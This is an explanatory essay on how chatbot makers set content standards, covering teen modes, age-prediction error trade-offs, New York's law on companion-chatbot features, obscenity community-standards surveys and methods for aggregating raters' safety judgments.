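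Protecting children was only part of the reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's well-being advisory board unanimously opposed the plan. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", a phrase prompted by cases where people had become attached to ChatGPT and taken their own lives. An age check does not answer that objection, because a lonely adult may be more vulnerable than many seventeen-year-olds. OpenAI's advisers were not willing to assume that adults could handle erotic conversations, as Frankfurter had assumed they could handle the books in question.

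OpenAI went ahead with the version for teenagers, announcing principles for users aged thirteen to seventeen in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Under these principles, the model should put safety ahead of other goals, treat teenagers neither as adults nor as small children, and take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual role-play, graphic content, drugs and body image. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

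In August 2026, OpenAI turned these principles into a separate product, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, told the Associated Press that the protections should work even if a family never sets up parental controls (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*).

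A sixteen-year-old writing a war story for school is a hard case for these rules. The legal test for sexual material includes whether a work has serious value for minors, so a good novel with some explicit scenes can pass. OpenAI's announcements describe the extra protections mainly by subject, including graphic content. If the model applies that list regardless of the story's purpose, the student may get a less graphic massacre scene than those in novels a school library would lend.

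Testing also suggests that the teen version of ChatGPT does not always follow its own rules. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for safer media for children, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that promised safeguards did not work. A provider therefore has to make sure the safeguards work as well as identify which users are minors.

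Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, makes the opposite complaint, that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but withholds the improvements from adults. The company could answer this objection by letting any adult choose the stricter version, and that choice would not require proof of age.

### Meta's leaked rules and the PG-13 standard

In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The guidelines had a separate standard for minors, but few parents would have accepted it, and they could not object because they had never seen it.

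Two months later, Meta adopted the American film rating PG-13 as its guide to what teenagers should see on Instagram and hear from its AI. The rating is a warning to parents that parts of a film may be unsuitable for children under thirteen. One advantage of using it is that most American parents already know roughly what it permits.

PG-13 is much stricter than the law. Thomas wrote in *Paxton* that the Texas statute could not conceivably cover a PG-13 film, or even one rated R, which children under seventeen may see only with an adult. The standard is also hard to transfer to a chatbot. Film raters watch a finished film before they classify it, while Meta has to apply the rating to a conversation that could turn to any subject. A reply that would be acceptable as one line in a PG-13 film might not be acceptable as the fiftieth such reply in an evening.

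### How age prediction misplaces people

Ortutay reports that OpenAI estimates whether a user is under eighteen from signs such as the kinds of questions they ask, and puts likely minors in the teen version. It does not check every user's identity, and when it isn't confident of someone's age, it defaults to the teen version. Adults placed there by mistake can verify their age to leave, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

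Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and its age prediction is wrong for 5 percent of each group. Then 0.5 million minors get the adult version and 4.5 million adults get the restricted one. Almost a third of the 14 million people who get the restricted version are adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

The company can change these numbers without improving the system. If the system scores each user on how young they seem, the company chooses the score above which it restricts a user. The table assumes that minors' and adults' scores form two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

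| Share of minors the system misses | Minors in the adult version | Adults in the restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 million | 0.6 million |
| 10% | 1 million | 2 million |
| 5% | 0.5 million | 4.5 million |
| 1% | 0.1 million | 15.1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.01 million | 37.9 million |

The fewer minors the company misses, the more adults it must restrict to catch each additional one. Cutting the share of missed minors from 10 to 5 percent restricts five more adults for every extra minor caught. Cutting it from 5 to 1 percent restricts about 26, and from 1 to 0.1 percent about 250. If the company restricts everyone, it misses no minors but limits adults to what is fit for children, as Michigan's law did.

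To choose a row, the company must weigh the harm of giving a minor the adult version against the loss to an adult who gets the restricted version, much as in the calculation about Anthropic's imagined senders.

In this example, the 5 percent row is best if misplacing a minor is nine times as bad as misplacing an adult, and the 1 percent row is best if it is about 85 times as bad. A company that chooses equal error rates because they look fair has therefore made a judgment about the relative harm of the two errors, perhaps without noticing.

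The losses also vary with the request. An adult who wants help with algebra loses almost nothing in the teen version, but the novelist may not get the chapter written. A company could therefore vary the evidence of age it requires by type of content, accepting an estimate for a bloody battle scene and requiring proof for erotica. OpenAI's original plan did this in part, since it promised erotica only to verified adults.

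The real error rates may be higher than 5 percent. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week, the system would mistake 12 million of them for adults. OpenAI replied that the system met industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof. The 12 percent figure is hard to judge on its own, because a company can lower it by restricting more adults.

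User complaints will not accurately reflect the company's errors either, because teenagers in the adult version have good reason to keep quiet, while adults in the teen version have a reason to object. To find out how many minors it misses, the company needs to test the system on people whose ages it already knows.

### The privacy objection

Most adults misclassified as minors could correct the error by verifying their age, but some will refuse. Kagan argued in *Paxton* that proving one's age to a pornographic website is unlike showing ID at a club, because the visitor gives information about themselves and their tastes to an operator who might sell it, lose it to hackers or have to hand it over to a court.

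Thomas replied that websites and the firms that check ages for them have every incentive to protect users' privacy. He added that embarrassment about pornography has never exempted the industry from regulation, and that some sites have required proof of age for decades. His argument about incentives is weak, since companies with good reasons to protect data still lose it. The history of age checks shows that some customers accept them, but it doesn't show how many others left rather than prove their age.

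The objection is probably stronger for a chatbot than for a video site. A person may have told the chatbot about an illness, a marriage or a crime, and an identity document would attach a legal name to all of it. Altman said OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy for teenagers, but adults who have to prove their age also give up some privacy.

Age prediction reduces this problem because most adults never have to show a document. It also saves money. The trial judge in *Paxton* found that checks cost at least $40,000 per 100,000 people, or 40 cents each. Checking all 90 million adults in the example would cost $36 million, while checking only the 4.5 million the system misclassified would cost $1.8 million. But prediction also intrudes on privacy, because the company has to analyse the behaviour of people who never asked for anything unsuitable for a child.

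A better reply than Thomas's is that an outside firm could confirm that a user is over eighteen and pass on only that answer. The chatbot company would not learn the user's name, and the firm would not see the conversations. Users would still have to trust the firm to delete their documents. Kagan's version of scrutiny would have encouraged Texas to look for less revealing methods, because she would have asked whether an equally effective check could burden adults less.

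### New York's chatbot law

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's bill *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*. The law adds a new article to the state's General Business Law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Fox Rothschild expected it to make New York the first state with an outright ban on certain AI companion features for minors.

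Silverstein (2026), a lawyer for adult businesses, writes in *New York Restricts AI Chatbot Features for Minors Beginning January 1, 2027* that the word "companion" is misleading because the definition can also cover general-purpose chatbots. Silverstein counts twelve categories of unsafe feature. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, present its replies as personal opinions, flatter the user, encourage the user to keep their conversations secret, or promote suicide, eating disorders or drug abuse.

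Most of these rules concern how a chatbot behaves towards the user, so searching for one offensive passage would often miss a violation. Forty compliments in an evening may be the kind of flattery legislators had in mind, even if each one is harmless. A company would have to evaluate the whole conversation to detect that, as with the forty notes that added up to stalking.

Silverstein says, however, that the law restricts a chatbot's use of personal information, such as details of the user's health, if it learned them more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This makes it harder for a chatbot to build false intimacy with a child. But unless the law makes an exception for safety, it might also prevent a chatbot from taking into account that a girl asking for a strict diet described an eating disorder last week.

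The rules could face a constitutional challenge. *Ginsberg* and *Paxton* allow a lower standard for minors only when the material is sexual, and flattery is not. The state might answer that it is regulating a product's design and not the ideas a chatbot expresses, but a ban on replies framed as opinions is hard to describe without mentioning their content.

Before the final version passed, The Business Council, a state business lobby, objected to the bill's broad definitions and age-verification mandate. It argued in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that companies would in effect have to block minors from useful tools. A company that cannot make a general-purpose chatbot comply might well do this, though it could also build a restricted version, as OpenAI has.

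The ban's effect on adults depends on what counts as proof of age. Fox Rothschild described the ban as protecting people under eighteen, but Silverstein says it also covers users the company has not established are adults. Most adults in New York will notice little change if a confident age prediction is enough, but if the state requires documents, every adult there will get the restricted version until they prove their age.

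## Whose offence counts: experiments with juries, surveys and raters

A company that gives minors a separate standard still has to find out what adults think. American courts leave this to jurors and expect them to know their community's standards without help. In March 1990, researchers instead ran a survey in Memphis, where a jury later convicted the couple who ran the Milpitas bulletin board.

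### What people in Memphis accepted

Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues (1995), in *Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence*, compared what was prosecuted as obscene in Memphis with what the community accepted. The federal government had charged three pornographic films as obscene in a case against a local business, Ellwest Stereo Theaters. The researchers phoned random numbers in Memphis and the surrounding counties and interviewed 496 adults, 123 of whom later came to watch a film and were paid $30.

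The researchers assigned the films at random. Seventy-five people watched one of the three charged films, which showed sex between consenting adults. Twenty-five watched an hour of scenes of violence against women from slasher films that ordinary video shops rented out, and 23 watched a film with no explicit content. Everyone answered questions before and after watching. A separate phone survey put some of the same questions to 478 people who had watched none of the films.

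| Question | Phone survey | Before watching | After watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it acceptable to you for adults to get pornographic films like these? | 57% | 81% | 77% |
| Does your community tolerate it? | 62% | 79% | 73% |
| Is it acceptable to you for adults to get violent films like these? | 53% | 79% | 58% |
| Does your community tolerate it? | 74% | 83% | 87% |

About three-quarters of the viewers accepted the films that the government was prosecuting. Support for the violent films, which no prosecutor could charge as obscene, fell sharply once people had seen the clips. Acceptance of the violent scenes themselves fell from 75 to 50 percent.

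The volunteers who had watched pornography still judged some kinds less acceptable than others. They also rated an imagined version with bondage and simulated rape, and another with actors under eighteen. On a scale from 1 (acceptable) to 8 (not acceptable), the scenes they had watched averaged 3.9, the version with bondage and simulated rape 5.5, and the version with actors under eighteen 7.3.

Ellwest paid for the study through its defence lawyers, one of whom co-wrote it. The people who agreed to watch were also more tolerant than their neighbours. Only 25 percent called themselves very religious, compared with 40 percent in the phone survey. Linz and colleagues estimated how the people who refused would have answered, and still found majorities in favour of the films under all but their most extreme assumptions. But in the phone survey only 52 percent accepted the sexual scenes themselves,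 and with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, the true figure could be just under half.

The result for violence is weaker because it rests on about 25 people, so a finding of 50 percent is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. This makes the study poor evidence that most people in Memphis rejected slasher films, though it is still good evidence that a great many accepted films that prosecutors assumed they would reject. It does not show that the Milpitas jury was wrong, because the survey did not cover the more extreme material in the couple's files.

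The survey's question about prurience failed. Viewers were asked whether a film appealed to any "unhealthy, shameful, or morbid interest in sex" that they might have, which is close to the legal definition. Fewer than one in five said yes, but viewers gave much the same answers when they imagined films with rape or child actors. Linz and colleagues suspect that few people will admit to a shameful interest in anything. If so, a survey can measure offensiveness much better than prurience, and a prosecutor has to prove both.

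### Whether jurors know their neighbours

Courts allow surveys as evidence of community standards but do not require them, and a jury may ignore one. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court said jurors may draw on their own knowledge of what the average person in their community thinks. The defence cannot insist on testing jurors on that knowledge. According to Justia's summary of *Smith v. United States* (1977), a man charged with mailing obscene material in Iowa tried to ask potential jurors what they knew about local standards on sex and nudity, but the trial judge would not allow the questions. The Supreme Court thought the answers would not have been useful.

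An earlier experiment, published in 1991, gives some reason to doubt the Court's confidence. Linz and other researchers found that people in Charlotte, North Carolina, personally accepted films charged as obscene there but believed that their neighbours did not. The city had just had two years of well-publicized obscenity arrests and a trial that ended in guilty verdicts. The researchers suggested that residents had inferred their neighbours' opinions from the arrests, and called this "prosecution-induced intolerance". If they were right, a prosecutor helps to create the standard that the jury then applies. People who think they are in the minority may also keep quiet, so nobody corrects the mistake.

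In Memphis, viewers seemed to make the opposite error about violence, overestimating the community's tolerance. Only 58 percent accepted the slasher films, but 87 percent thought the community tolerated them, perhaps because every video shop had them. This comparison is shaky, though, because the questionnaire used "acceptable" for the viewer's own standard and "tolerated" for the community's, and people can tolerate things they don't find acceptable.

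Older surveys disagree about where people get their idea of the community's standards. In one, published in 1990, the best predictor of that idea was the person's own standards. On that result, jurors who think they are describing their neighbours are mostly describing themselves, as Judge Woolsey feared he might. Another survey, done in a southern community and published in 1983, found little consistency between people's own standards and the ones they attributed to the community. That leaves it unclear what jurors would be describing.

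In 1988 a federal judge rejected a phone poll because the people who answered had not seen the magazines and videos on trial. The appeal court agreed that asking about nudity is "a far cry from showing the materials". The Memphis researchers met this objection by showing the films, but lost three-quarters of the people they had interviewed. A survey that only describes the material can reach a fair sample, but the people in it don't quite know what they are judging, while a survey that shows it gets informed answers only from people willing to look. AI companies face the same choice, since people who accept paid work labelling disturbing text may be harder to shock than people who turn it down.

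### A hundred raters for every conversation

Most companies and researchers who label chatbot conversations use three to five raters for each one, which is too few to reveal a pattern in who objects. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations. The chatbot is now several generations old, but the study is mainly about the raters, and people's disagreements probably change more slowly than models do.

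The conversations came from people who were trying to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each rater saw up to five turns and judged the last reply with the earlier ones in view. Everyone had the same unit of evaluation, so it can't explain why their verdicts differed. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, defined by three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories.

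They then removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104. Some had answered suspiciously fast, and others had given every conversation the same label. But someone who honestly thinks that nothing a chatbot writes is unsafe would do the same, so removing these raters can exclude people with unusual opinions as well as careless ones.

About 60 percent of the ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure". If a third of people would call a reply unsafe, a random panel of three has about a one in four chance of labelling it unsafe by majority vote, so the label can depend on which raters are chosen.

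In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their verdict differed from the raters' majority in 34 percent of cases. In nearly all of these, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The experts' knowledge of the company's rules, which they help to write, may explain part of the gap. "Unsafe" also covered much more than offence. A conversation counted as unsafe if the answer to any of sixteen questions was "yes", including questions about misinformation and the promotion of brands.

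Differences between groups were less clear. Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some characteristics affected safety ratings more than others. A related analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), found no clear difference by race alone or gender alone after controlling for other characteristics, but it did find differences when it considered the two together. Among Asian raters, women reported fewer safety problems than men, while among White and South Asian raters, women reported more. A company that compared all women with all men could see these differences cancel out and conclude that gender was irrelevant.

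*D3CODE* (2024) extended this kind of work to 21 countries, collecting judgments of offensive language from 4,309 people. It argues that disagreement about what is offensive can be traced to people's moral values as well as their society's norms. If that is right, two people from the same city may disagree more than two people from different continents who share a view of, say, authority or purity. Knowing where raters live would then help explain their disagreements but leave many of them unexplained.

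### Four ways to combine the same votes

Suppose 100 raters read a chatbot's joke about an ethnic minority. Twenty of the raters belong to that minority, and 16 of them (80 percent) flag the joke. Of the other 80 raters, 8 (10 percent) flag it, which brings the total to 24. In the table, a company blocks the joke if the share who flag it is above 50 percent.

| Rule | Figure that decides | Verdict |
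|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24 of 100 raters | Allowed |
| Average | 24% | Allowed |
| Most-affected group | 80% | Blocked |
| Likely users, if one in ten belongs to the minority | 17% | Allowed |
| Likely users, if seven in ten do | 59% | Blocked |

The first two rules agree here, but a majority vote records only that the joke passed. An average keeps the 24 percent figure, so a more cautious company could set its limit at 20 percent and block the joke. Neither rule shows who objected. The average would be the same for a joke that about a quarter of each group disliked, although nobody could say that joke was at one group's expense.

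With only three raters, as is common, the result is even less informative, because about half of the panels drawn from this pool would include no one from the minority.

Going by the most-affected group fixes this, and there is a good argument for it when the group knows something others miss. The sixteen may have recognized an old slur that most of the eighty had never heard, which would make them more like expert witnesses than Cockburn's susceptible readers. But they may simply dislike jokes about themselves, even affectionate ones, and then the rule would let one group veto what everyone else can ask for. The company can only tell which is true by asking raters for their reasons.

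It also has to choose the affected group before it looks at the votes. If it searches through every group for the highest figure, it recreates the strictest-community problem from *Ashcroft v. ACLU*. Chance can also produce a high figure in one group even when the groups do not differ. With twelve groups of ten raters, as DICES planned, and a reply that 30 percent of people in every group would flag, there is about a 44 percent chance that six or more raters in at least one group will flag it.

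The rule based on likely users resembles the likely-reader test in British law. It suits a chatbot with a known audience, and in this example the verdict changes once more than 57 percent of users belong to the minority. Its weakness is that the people a joke is about are often not the people who ask for it. Also, if members of the minority leave the service because of its jokes, their share of users falls and the rule becomes more permissive, which can drive more of them away.

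A flag also doesn't show whether the rater thinks the chatbot should refuse. Linz and colleagues cite a 1993 poll in which most Americans opposed government regulation of television programmes, even though many believed that sex and violence on television were corrupting the country. Some of the 24 raters might find the joke offensive and still think that a chatbot should write it for an adult who asks. If a company wants to know whether raters think its chatbot should refuse, it should ask them directly.

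### Disagreement as a gap in the rule

Raters sometimes disagree because they have understood the rule differently, which has nothing to do with whose offence counts. Berlin and Swanda treat every disagreement as having this cause, and rewrite the definition instead of taking a vote.

Their 2026 results suggest that this explains a good deal. They had one model label the same conversations under different companies' definitions, then compared the sets of labels with each other and with human annotators' labels. For hate speech, any two sets differed on at most about 20 conversations in 1,000. For nonviolent crime, different definitions produced different labels for between 209 and 587 in 1,000. Differences in sensitivity can't explain that, because the same model applied every definition.

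The method works less well for the joke. A company could write a rule that permits affectionate jokes about minorities and forbids demeaning ones, then add fifty examples. Raters would agree more often, but only because someone had already decided which examples were demeaning. In Berlin and Swanda's system, that person is whoever approves changes to the definition. That person now chooses the audience, a choice the raters used to make, and it is harder to see than it would be in a table of votes.

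A better definition helps when people disagree about what a rule covers. If they understand the rule but still disagree about what is demeaning, the company needs to know who they are.

### Choosing the jury

In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues at Stanford proposed *jury learning*, which makes the choice of audience explicit. They trained a model to predict how each rater would label a text, instead of training a classifier on the majority's labels. The developer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom six belong to the group that a comment targets. The system repeatedly fills the seats with raters who match, predicts their votes and reports the typical verdict. Juries chosen by people who work on moderation changed the outcome for 14 percent of the texts.

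In the example of the joke, the outcome depends almost entirely on how many jurors come from the minority. If it takes seven of twelve votes to block the joke, the chance of a block is well under 1 percent with two jurors from the minority, about 17 percent with six, and about 79 percent with nine.

The obvious objection is that a developer could determine the verdict by choosing the jury. Courts draw potential jurors from the community, and although lawyers may reject some of them, neither side can choose the whole jury. Gordon's jurors also never meet. A court jury might change its mind after one member explained the slur, whereas the software only estimates how each person would have voted alone. Those estimates may be poor for small groups, because the model has the least data about them.

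The best reply is that the developer also chooses a jury under the ordinary method, by deciding where to recruit raters and then taking a majority. If 80 percent of the panel belongs to one group because of who answered an advertisement, the developer has still chosen that panel. Jury learning at least produces a list of seats that outsiders could criticize, though this would matter only if the developer published the list and settled it before seeing which verdicts it produced.

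### Asking the public

A company can also ask the public to help write the rules, so that it doesn't have to pick a panel for every text. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic trained a model on the results. Roughly half of the public's ideas overlapped with the company's own constitution at the time.

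In 2025, OpenAI had more than 1,000 people from several countries rank possible replies to difficult requests, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not.

Ranking actual replies is probably better than voting on principles, for the reason the judges gave in 1988. People in Memphis barely changed their minds about pornography after seeing it, but acceptance of violent films fell by more than a quarter after an hour of viewing them. A vote on the principle "allow graphic violence in fiction" might have a different result from a vote on the novelist's massacre chapter. Voters would also need to read the whole chapter, which takes much longer than ranking four short replies.

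Both experiments were small and advisory. A survey of a thousand people can estimate average opinion to within about three percentage points, but if only twenty of them belong to a particular minority, the margin of error for that minority is more than twenty points. The companies also chose the questions, recruited the participants and decided which suggestions to adopt. Legislators do all of this too, but voters can remove them.

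### Local standards and the people they exclude

The last proposal is to adapt the model to the place or the user instead of looking for one answer. Banerjee's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, proposes adjusting a model's internal parameters separately for each language and using cultural cues to respect local social norms. But language is a rough guide to those norms. Spanish speakers in Madrid, rural Guatemala and Los Angeles may want quite different things from a war novel.

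A more serious worry is that local standards can entrench prejudice. Suppose 70 percent of raters in one country flag an ordinary love story because the couple are two men. A chatbot that follows their ratings will refuse or alter such stories for everyone there, including gay readers, who have the most to lose. *Mishkin* similarly allowed obscenity law to condemn a book for pleasing a minority and disgusting the majority. Adapting to each user avoids this harm, since a gay reader could ask for the story and get it. But it can't protect the people a text is about, because a user who enjoys ethnic slurs will set the filter to allow them.

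Defenders of local standards can answer that a single global standard also reflects the views of particular people, in practice the company's staff and the raters it hires, who may all live in one or two countries. All the raters of the 350 DICES conversations were American. A rule that they found neutral might strike people in Jakarta or Lagos as prudish or crude, and those people would have had no say in it.

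Both points have force, and they suggest adapting to local standards on swearing, gore and sexual detail, since communities can differ on how explicit to be without necessarily wronging anyone. They don't suggest adapting to objections to the presence of a certain kind of person. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Pope v. Illinois* when it let communities decide what is offensive but refused to let a work's value depend on local popularity.

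A company can test whether raters object to sexual detail or to a gay couple by showing them two versions of the same love story, identical except that the couple is two men in the first and a man and a woman in the second. If 70 percent flag the first version and 65 percent the second, most of them probably object to the love scene, and a local setting for sexual detail would be reasonable. If the figures are 70 and 5, they object to the couple, and the company should not build that objection into its filter. Someone who thinks the two couples are morally different will reject this test, because it assumes that they deserve equal treatment. The company would be imposing that assumption on the country, and it should say so in its policy instead of presenting the result as what local raters wanted.
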